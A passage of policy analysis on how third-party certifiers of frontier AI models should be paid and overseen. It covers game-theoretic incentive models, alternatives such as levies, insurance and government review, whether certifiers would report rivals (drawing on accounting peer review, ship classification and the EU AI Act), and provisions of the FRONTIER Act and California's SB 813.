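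Suppose two companies are racing to bring a new AI system to market. The prize is worth 100 and safety costs 1. Cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, but carries a 60 per cent risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If both companies are safe, they have equal chances of winning, so each expects 50 − 1 = 49. If only one cuts corners and its certifier is careless, that company expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60, so it is better off taking the risk. But if both cut corners, each expects only 30. Each company would prefer both to be safe, but neither has a reason to be safe alone.

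A careful certifier deters companies from cutting corners because it slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. Cutting corners against a safe rival is then worth 44, less than the 49 from staying safe. But careful certification is harder to fund because it costs more than careless certification.

The table gives each certifier's profit per company if careful testing costs $10 million more than careless testing and the government's reward is $12 million. Bova and colleagues' example uses the same ratio. Under a "bounty", the government pays a certifier only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government pays the certifier by default but takes the money back if the certifier misses an unsafe company.

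| How companies behave | Bounty: careful certifier | Bounty: careless certifier | Vigilant incentive: careful certifier | Vigilant incentive: careless certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −$10m | $0 | $2m | $12m |
| Always cut corners | −$2.8m | $0 | −$5.7m | $0 |
| Safe only under a careful certifier | −$10m | $0 | $2m | $0 |

With a bounty, careful testing loses money in every row. A larger bounty would not solve the problem, because a certifier earns it by catching offenders, while the public benefits mainly from offences being prevented. At $20 million, a careful certifier would make $2 million if companies always cut corners. But once companies noticed that it was careful, they would behave safely, and it would lose $10 million because it had nobody to catch. It would then stop investing, and companies would go back to cutting corners.

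Bounties could also tempt certifiers to exaggerate or invent dangers. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could do the same if it gave the best ratings, and so the most future work, to the certifiers that reported the most violations.

The vigilant incentive works in the bottom row, where companies respond to how closely their certifier watches them. The careful certifier keeps its $12 million because its companies are safe, while the careless one must return it. A reward just above the $10 million cost of careful testing is enough, but some certifiers in the model remain careless. If companies become safe out of habit, as in the top row, a certifier can save $10 million by testing less, and unsafe behaviour may return.

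The FRONTIER Act's rule on substandard models resembles a vigilant incentive, because a certifier keeps its future profits unless it misses a serious fault. The bill would punish that failure by withdrawing the certifier's licence, whereas Bova and colleagues use repayment. Repayment is a smaller penalty, so officials might be more willing to impose it. They would need to hold the money until they had checked the certifier's work, because a failing certifier might otherwise spend it first.

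### The assumptions behind vigilant incentives

The model's result depends heavily on how often the government discovers certifiers' failures. In the table, the government always discovers when a careless certifier has missed an unsafe company. If it discovered only 30 per cent of these failures, a careless certifier would usually keep its payment, and the reward would have to exceed $33 million per company to make careful testing worthwhile ($10 million ÷ 0.3). The reward would do little without back-checks, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently.

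The model also leaves out the problem this section began with, because companies in it cannot shop for a certifier after seeing how strict it is. The model matches them with one, and they can respond only by changing how safely they behave. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more for a favourable certifier, which is one reason they assume that careful testing is less profitable. They do not model bribery or capture, and they warn that the prize for being first to market might be worth more than anything the government offers. Their result therefore supports vigilant incentives most strongly when someone other than the developer chooses the certifier.

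The numbers of companies and certifiers also matter. In a market with 50 companies, certifiers have many examples to copy, but five frontier developers and their certifiers would study one another individually and might plan several moves ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore regard their approach as a first approximation. The model also treats a company's safety as a simple choice, so it leaves out developers that try to be safe and fail.

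### What would certifiers compete for instead?

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The main alternatives differ in how much competition they preserve.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier? | Who pays? | What do certifiers compete for? | Main weakness |
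|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current proposals | The developer | Usually the developer | Developers' business | Repeat business can reward leniency |
| Government assignment | Officials or a lottery | The developer, at a fixed fee, or a common pool | Licences and future assignments | A developer may be stuck with a poor certifier |
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | Developers jointly | The fund's contracts | One buyer's errors affect every assessment |
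| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Insurers' business | Insurers cannot cover the largest losses |
| Direct government review | No private certifier is necessary | Taxpayers or developers | Subcontracts, if any | Limited expertise and political pressure |

#### Assignment by government

Assigning certifiers to developers ends competition for developers' favour, but certifiers could still compete on accuracy if their results affected how much work they received. For example, a certifier that found 95 per cent of planted faults might get two developers, while one that found 60 per cent got none. With a fixed fee, a certifier would also profit from finding the same faults at lower cost. These incentives would keep much of the innovation Hadfield and Clark hope for, although developers would not share the savings until the government lowered the fee.

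The main weakness of having officials assign certifiers is that a developer could not leave one that was slow, incompetent or careless with secrets. A right to ask for a replacement would help, but only if officials, not the developer, decided whether the complaint was justified. Otherwise developers would soon complain about every strict certifier. Officials may also have favourites, which is an argument for a lottery among certifiers that meet a minimum score.

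#### A pooled levy

A levy would make all developers pay into a common fund. This would achieve little if each developer could still choose its own certifier, since the certifier would have the same reason to please the developer. A plan in Tech Policy Press would therefore have the fund select and pay assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and philanthropists could contribute to it.

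The cost would be manageable, since a team of 50 specialists would take less than 1 per cent of a top-tier developer's AI budget. The Gujarat experiment does not show whether companies would accept such a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. A developer that provided a fifth of the fund could threaten to stop contributing after a critical report if contributions were voluntary, but not if the law required them.

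Certifiers would then compete for a single buyer. If the fund's managers cared about safety and could recognise good work, this would be better than competing for developers' business. But if they preferred cheap assessments or familiar methods, a certifier with a better idea would have nobody else to sell it to. Splitting the money between two funds would give certifiers some choice of buyer, provided developers could not pick the fund that oversaw them.

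#### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. An insurer that covers $10 billion of damage has far more to lose from a missed danger than a certifier with a $72 million licence. It would want assessors who found problems, so certifiers would compete for its business on accuracy. Brundage expects insurers to demand independent audits even if the law does not require them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

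The developer would still choose its insurer. Suppose three insurers honestly estimate the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per cent. Leaving aside profit and running costs, they would charge $50 million, $100 million and $150 million. The developer would pick the cheapest, which is the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. Unlike a lenient certifier, an insurer that underestimated the risk would eventually have to pay the claim, but it might collect premiums for decades first.

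Insurance gives the weakest incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the insurer's payout is capped. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its insurer will pay no more than $10 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year to society but $100 million to the insurer. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $2.5 billion a year and the insurer $50 million. If the safeguard cost the developer $200 million a year in lost sales, the insurer could not afford a premium discount large enough to cover it.

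Requiring more insurance would bring the insurer's interests closer to the public's, but perhaps no company would sell it. Insurers have already asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. American nuclear operators stretch limited insurance capacity by sharing large losses. They carry about $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar arrangement for AI would still cover only a small fraction of a $500 billion loss, so the government would in effect insure the rest and would need its own assessment of the danger.

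#### Direct government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed that the government review AI models directly. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest, since the reviewers would not need developers' business. Certifiers might still compete for subcontracts, but there would be no market of licensed certifiers and no licence to withdraw. If the reviewing agency did poor work, the remedies would be new managers, a court case or an election.

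In Bova and colleagues' model, government testers reduce risk more than private certifiers if they detect as many unsafe companies as careful certifiers do, because government testers never become careless. The private market still does better overall in the model, because government testers keep slowing companies down when the danger is small enough that society would prefer faster progress, whereas private certifiers stop investing when testing is unprofitable. This advantage shrinks as the possible harm to outsiders grows. For the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act covers, careless private testing is a much more serious problem than overly strict government testing.

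The assumption of equal skill is generous to governments, which struggle to match developers' salaries. Ministers who want a national company to win can also put pressure on public reviewers, and officials can grow too close to industry even when they don't depend on its fees, as the FAA did with Boeing. But direct review is more practical for the few frontier developers than it would be for thousands of factories. Fifty specialists for each of five developers would cost about $115 million a year at AVERI's cost per person, not far above the $100 million once proposed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the law later covered 50 developers, the government would need 2,500 specialists and would find it much harder to manage without private certifiers.

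## Would certifiers report their rivals' failures?

A certifier that loses clients to a careless competitor has a reason to expose it. Hadfield and Clark expect certifiers to monitor one another, "perhaps" revealing those that cheat to gain market share. The government would then get free help from the people best able to judge a certifier's work. For this to work, a certifier would have to see its rival's failure, gain more than it lost by reporting it, and persuade officials that the report was true. Each of these conditions is doubtful in a small market.

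### What a rival can see

Anyone with access to a released model can attack it, so a certifier could test a model that a competitor had assessed and discover, for example, that it gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. This would not prove that the competitor had been careless, because the competitor might have found the same weakness, told the government and recommended a fix that the developer never made. Outsiders also cannot test models that a developer uses only internally.

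Published reports would help a rival tell whether a certifier's failure came from carelessness or bad luck. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, requires each report to describe its methods and the materials the certifier reviewed, so a redacted copy might show that one certifier had tried 50 attacks where others tried 5,000. But the developer may redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of what a rival would need. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask for a review of a redaction. The bill also exempts reports held by the government from freedom of information requests.

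A certifier learns much more about a rival's work when both have dealt with the same developer. Suppose a certifier reports that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, the developer replaces the certifier, and a competitor approves the same safeguards two months later. The first certifier knows what the second overlooked. The government hardly needs a tip in this case, because it receives both reports under the bill and an official only has to compare them. A tip would be more valuable if the first certifier had given only an informal opinion before the developer went elsewhere, because the government would have no record of it.

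### Why a certifier might keep quiet

Suppose five certifiers each have clients worth $40 million in future profits, and one certifier is failing. If the government withdrew that certifier's licence, the other four would share its clients equally and gain $10 million each. The chance that the government acts on a report is 0.3, so a certifier that reports its rival expects to gain $3 million.

Reporting also has costs. Developers may avoid a certifier that is known for informing on others, and the accused certifier may sue for defamation. If these costs come to $5 million, the certifier will keep quiet. In general, it reports only if

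p(V/n + R) ≥ c

where p is the chance that the government acts, V is the value of the failing certifier's clients, n is the number of rivals that would share them, R is any reward the government pays when it acts, and c is the cost of reporting. A reward of about $6.7 million would be enough here, because 0.3 × ($10 million + $6.7 million) is $5 million.

The four rivals would together gain $12 million from a report, more than twice what it costs. But each receives its share whoever makes the report, so each would rather let another do it. They could split the cost by complaining jointly through a trade association, although an association would also make it easier for them to agree not to report one another.

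Having fewer certifiers does not necessarily make reporting more likely. A single rival would take over all $40 million of business, so it would report if the chance of the government acting were at least 12.5 per cent. But governments hesitate to close one of only two certifiers. If the chance fell to 10 per cent, the rival would expect to gain $4 million, which is too little to justify reporting, and would still keep quiet.

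These figures assume that exposure drives clients towards more careful certifiers. Clark and Hadfield cite research by Baghai and Becker, who found that after Standard & Poor's had to withdraw some ratings because of errors, it recovered from the damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. An AI certifier that survived a scandal might win back developers in the same way, leaving its accuser with fewer clients than before.

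A scandal can also hurt the certifier that reveals it. If one certifier's failure reduced trust in all of them and cut the value of the reporter's existing business by 5 per cent, the reporter would lose $2 million of its $10 million gain. The reward would have to rise to about $8.7 million. A 25 per cent fall would cancel the gain. This danger is greater in a voluntary scheme like California's, where developers who lose faith in certification can stop buying it.

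Retaliation could matter more than any of these costs. In the example, the accused certifier has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose it would then report a lapse by its accuser, and the government would act on that report with the same probability of 0.3. The accuser's expected loss from retaliation is 0.7 × 0.3 × $40 million, or $8.4 million, and the reward needed to persuade it to report rises to almost $35 million.

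A certifier that has made no mistakes has less to fear from a rival reporting it in return, but the science is immature, and few certifiers will be sure that their own work is free of mistakes. They could therefore avoid reporting each other without ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. This is easiest to sustain when a few firms expect to compete with each other for years, as they probably would in frontier AI certification.

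The truce would be especially strong if several certifiers had relied on the same faulty laboratory, because any certifier that exposed the problem would also expose itself. Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels and often overcome it by sparing the first member to confess. A licensing authority could promise that the first certifier to report a shared fault would keep its licence, but the FRONTIER Act's mandatory grounds for withdrawal would leave little room for such a promise.

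### What happened when accounting firms reviewed each other

For about 25 years, American accounting firms that audited public companies had to let other firms inspect their work. Reviews took place every three years (CNN, 2002), and the firm under review chose and paid its reviewer. Peer review removed two of the obstacles a certifier would face in reporting a rival on its own initiative, because the reviewer could read its rival's files and its job was to criticise the work.

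The best-known review was Deloitte & Touche's examination of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001) reported that Deloitte had just completed the review when Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and wanted to do more work on the issues the collapse had raised. The extended review covered 240 audits for the year to 31 August. It found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

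Deloitte found faults but still gave a favourable verdict. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists weaknesses in the documentation of some audits, in communication with clients' audit committees, and in the letters in which clients' managers vouch for the information they have given. Within nine months, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

This does not show that Deloitte was protecting Andersen. Deloitte judged the firm's system of quality control, and a firm can have sound procedures in most of its offices while one team gives in to an important client. But the case shows that a rival's inspection may reveal little, even with access to the files and a scandal showing where to look. An AI certifier could also have good procedures overall and still be lenient with the developer that provides most of its income.

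According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by CNN, SEC staff thought that peer reviews of the Big Five accounting firms often contained major mistakes, which the final assessments ignored. With only five firms of that size, a firm that reviewed another harshly could expect one of the others to inspect it before long.

At least one large firm reviewed a competitor harshly. PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed KPMG and found many violations of auditing standards. The SEC considered five of the audits invalid because KPMG had conflicts of interest with the clients, according to press reports summarised by CFO, a publication for finance executives. The results were the worst from a large firm's peer review in 15 years, according to a letter quoted in those reports.

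The most systematic evidence is more encouraging. In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) tested whether clients learned anything from the reviewers' opinions. Accounting firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. Hilary and Lennox conclude that the opinions gave credible information about differences in firms' quality.

The finding suggests that some reviewers were willing to criticise competitors, and that clients took the criticism seriously. It cannot show that reviewers caught every bad firm, since clients can react only to written criticism. The clients' response also depends on their preferring a better auditor, perhaps because investors and lenders trust that auditor's reports. New York drivers had no such reason to avoid a lenient garage. AI developers might behave like audit clients if their customers and insurers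 cared about a certifier's reputation, but a developer that only needs a pass could use a rival's criticism to find a lenient certifier.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced these peer reviews with inspections by an independent board. According to LSE Business Review (2016), people often describe this change as trading expertise for independence, because they see government inspectors as less skilled in accounting but less tied to the profession. The same choice is harder in AI governance, because few people know how to test frontier models and many of them would work for certifiers.

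### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Competitors were not among the main sources.

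Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of who has information and who gains from using it. Employees often learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, but they usually suffer for revealing it. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee, that person claimed they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are often available in health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only discovered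 frauds.

These frauds were committed by ordinary companies, but inside knowledge is probably important for exposing certifiers' failures too. A certifier's staff know which tests it skipped and which findings a manager softened before the report went out, while a rival would have to infer these things from a redacted document. A government with a limited budget for rewards might therefore get more from offering them to certifiers' employees than to competing firms. Employees also have no clients to lose, although they would need protection from dismissal and some confidence that other certifiers would still hire them.

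### Passing on defects when a ship changes inspector

Shipping has a rule that makes competing certifiers share bad news without requiring them to accuse anyone. The certifiers, called classification societies, are private organisations that inspect ships and write technical standards for them. Shipowners choose and pay a society, and governments rely on its certificates. An owner can try to avoid an expensive repair by switching societies, which is the shipping version of certifier shopping.

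The danger became a public issue after the *Erika*, an ageing oil tanker, broke up off Brittany in December 1999. Several societies had certified the ship, and the last, the Italian society RINA, had taken it on the previous year. The EU responded to the disaster with stricter rules for the societies it recognises, and French courts later convicted RINA over its part in it.

Under EU Regulation 391/2009, when a ship moves between two recognised societies, the old society must promptly send the new one the ship's complete history and point out any overdue inspections, overdue repairs and limits on the ship's operation. The new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed the overdue inspections and repairs as the old society specified. It must also tell the old society when and where the work was done. An owner can still change societies to get a lower price or better service,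 but cannot avoid an overdue repair by doing so.

An equivalent rule for AI would require the old certifier to send the new one its past reports, test results, unresolved recommendations and a record of any limits on its access. The new certifier could not report favourably until the developer had corrected each outstanding fault or a new test had shown that the fault was not real. The exception for new tests matters because experts can disagree far more about a model's dangers than about a cracked steel plate, and one certifier's mistake could otherwise count against a developer indefinitely. Officials should have to approve each exception, because a lenient certifier could otherwise dismiss every fault.

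A handover file would mainly protect strict certifiers, because a developer could no longer escape their findings by switching certifiers. It would do less to expose lenient ones, whose files might list no faults. The new certifier could discover those omissions by comparing the file with its own test results. It would have a good reason to report them quickly, since any fault it left out of its first report would soon look like its own mistake.

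Regular changes of certifier would create more opportunities to discover a rival's failures. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent false reports, but each new auditor faced the same pressure to please the plant. Rotation is more likely to expose failures if the developer cannot choose the next certifier.

### What EU certifiers must tell one another

The EU's AI Act takes a related approach with notified bodies. Article 45 requires a notified body to tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws approval of a provider's quality management system (the provider's internal procedures for keeping products compliant). It must also tell them when it refuses, withdraws, suspends or otherwise restricts a certificate based on an AI system's technical documentation. Other bodies can ask which approvals and certificates it has issued. Bodies that assess the same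 types of AI system must share relevant information about negative results, and about positive results on request. They must keep the information confidential.

A notified body risks less by reporting its own refusal than by voluntarily accusing a rival, and its report attracts less suspicion. The law requires the report, so a provider has less reason to see it as betrayal. The body also describes its own decision, which it can document, instead of guessing at a competitor's motives. If a second body then approves the same system, it must do so knowing that the first refused.

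Even if certifiers share refusals, a provider can withdraw its application just before it is refused. The AI Act makes a provider declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which discourages it from trying several at once but not one after another. Under the EU's medical devices regulation, a notified body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application before a decision, and the manufacturer must disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals when it applies again. Article 45 of the AI Act has no similar rule about withdrawn applications.

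The duty also helps little when every notified body is lenient, because there will be few refusals to report. And a refusal by one body doesn't show that another was wrong to approve the system later, since the provider may have fixed the problem by then. For both reasons, the shared information is most useful for deciding which approvals officials should check first.

### Making reports cheaper and false ones costly

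A government could offer the $6.7 million reward from the earlier example, but it would do better to reduce the cost of reporting first. If that cost fell from $5 million to $600,000, a certifier with genuine evidence would report its rival without a reward, because it expects to gain $3 million.

A protected channel would make reporting less risky. Officials could keep the reporter's name secret, and the law could shield honest reports from claims for defamation or breach of confidence. Secrecy would be hard to maintain with five developers and perhaps as few certifiers, since a developer could often guess who had seen its systems. Guessing would be harder if the government already back-checked every certifier's work at unpredictable times, because it could respond to a tip by moving the next test forward, and nobody outside would know that there had been a tip.

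Cheap and secret reports would also help dishonest competitors. A certifier gains the same $10 million if the government wrongly withdraws a rival's licence. If officials act on one false accusation in 20, the expected gain from lying is $500,000, so a false accusation that costs $600,000 is unprofitable. Adding the $6.7 million reward raises the expected gain to about $830,000, which makes lying profitable. If officials could prove deliberate lying in half of all false accusations, a fine of $500,000 would remove the profit.

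The fine should apply only to accusations that the certifier knew were false. A certifier that reports a rival after honestly misreading an ambiguous test has done what the government wanted, and punishing it would discourage the reports that the protected channel was meant to encourage. Rewards should be paid only after an independent test confirms the fault. Officials should also keep an accusation confidential until then, because a rumour alone could drive away the accused certifier's clients and give the accuser most of what it wanted.

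### Paying a second certifier to look

The government could assign and pay a rival certifier to repeat part of an assessment, instead of waiting for rivals to volunteer information. This would combine the rival's expertise with officials' independence from the firms involved. The second certifier would see the same evidence as the first, and developers would have less reason to blame it for work the government had ordered.

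A certifier reviewing another's work would still have commercial interests. If it could win the client by discrediting the first certifier, it might exaggerate small faults, so the government could bar it from working for that developer for the next two years. If it expected the first certifier to review its own work later, it might be too lenient. With five certifiers, officials can avoid having any two review each other, but a chain of reviews would still lead back to the first certifier quite soon. Officials could plant a known fault in some assignments to see whether reviewers were going easy on one another.

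### What the American laws provide

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813, whose signed text the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, contain few of these measures.

| Measure | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Handover file when a developer changes certifier | None, but a new certifier can ask the developer for records it reasonably needs | None |
| Duty to tell other certifiers about refusals | None, but the developer must publish redacted reports | None |
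| Protected channel for reporting another certifier | None; the confidential channel covers critical safety incidents | None |
| Reward for a report that proves correct | None | None |
| Penalty for a false report about a rival | None specifically | None specifically, but such conduct could count against the certifier's designation |
| Access for a second certifier | Possible if the Under Secretary orders a new assessment from one | None |

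Regulations could fill some of the gaps in the federal bill. The Under Secretary must write rules on overseeing certifiers and could use them to require handover files, provided the rules protected trade secrets. California's agency could let rivals submit complaints under the procedures it writes for ending a designation. The law tells the agency to consult auditors and existing IVOs as appropriate.

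The FRONTIER Act gives certifiers one way to complain about each other. An IVO may refer "any violation" of section 5 to the Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general. Since that section forbids certifiers from knowingly misrepresenting facts in their reports, one certifier could apparently refer another. But the section's civil penalties apply only to developers, so a prosecutor could not use it to seek a fine against a certifier. The Under Secretary, who could withdraw the certifier's licence, is not among the officials who receive these referrals.

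The bill would also leave a certifier that reports a rival exposed to lawsuits. Its immunity for certifiers covers claims for losses from a catastrophe, which would not include a defamation claim by the rival. Developers may also impose confidentiality requirements to protect trade secrets, with no express exception for warning another certifier.

The bill's seven-day deadline for reporting that a favourable finding is "no longer valid" may be more useful. It covers "a prior assessment report's finding", which the bill does not limit to the certifier's own reports. On that reading, a certifier that took over a client and discovered that its predecessor had missed a serious fault would have to tell the government within a week. A certifier could object that "no longer valid" applies only to findings that were once correct. The regulations could settle this by stating that the duty covers a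 predecessor's mistakes.
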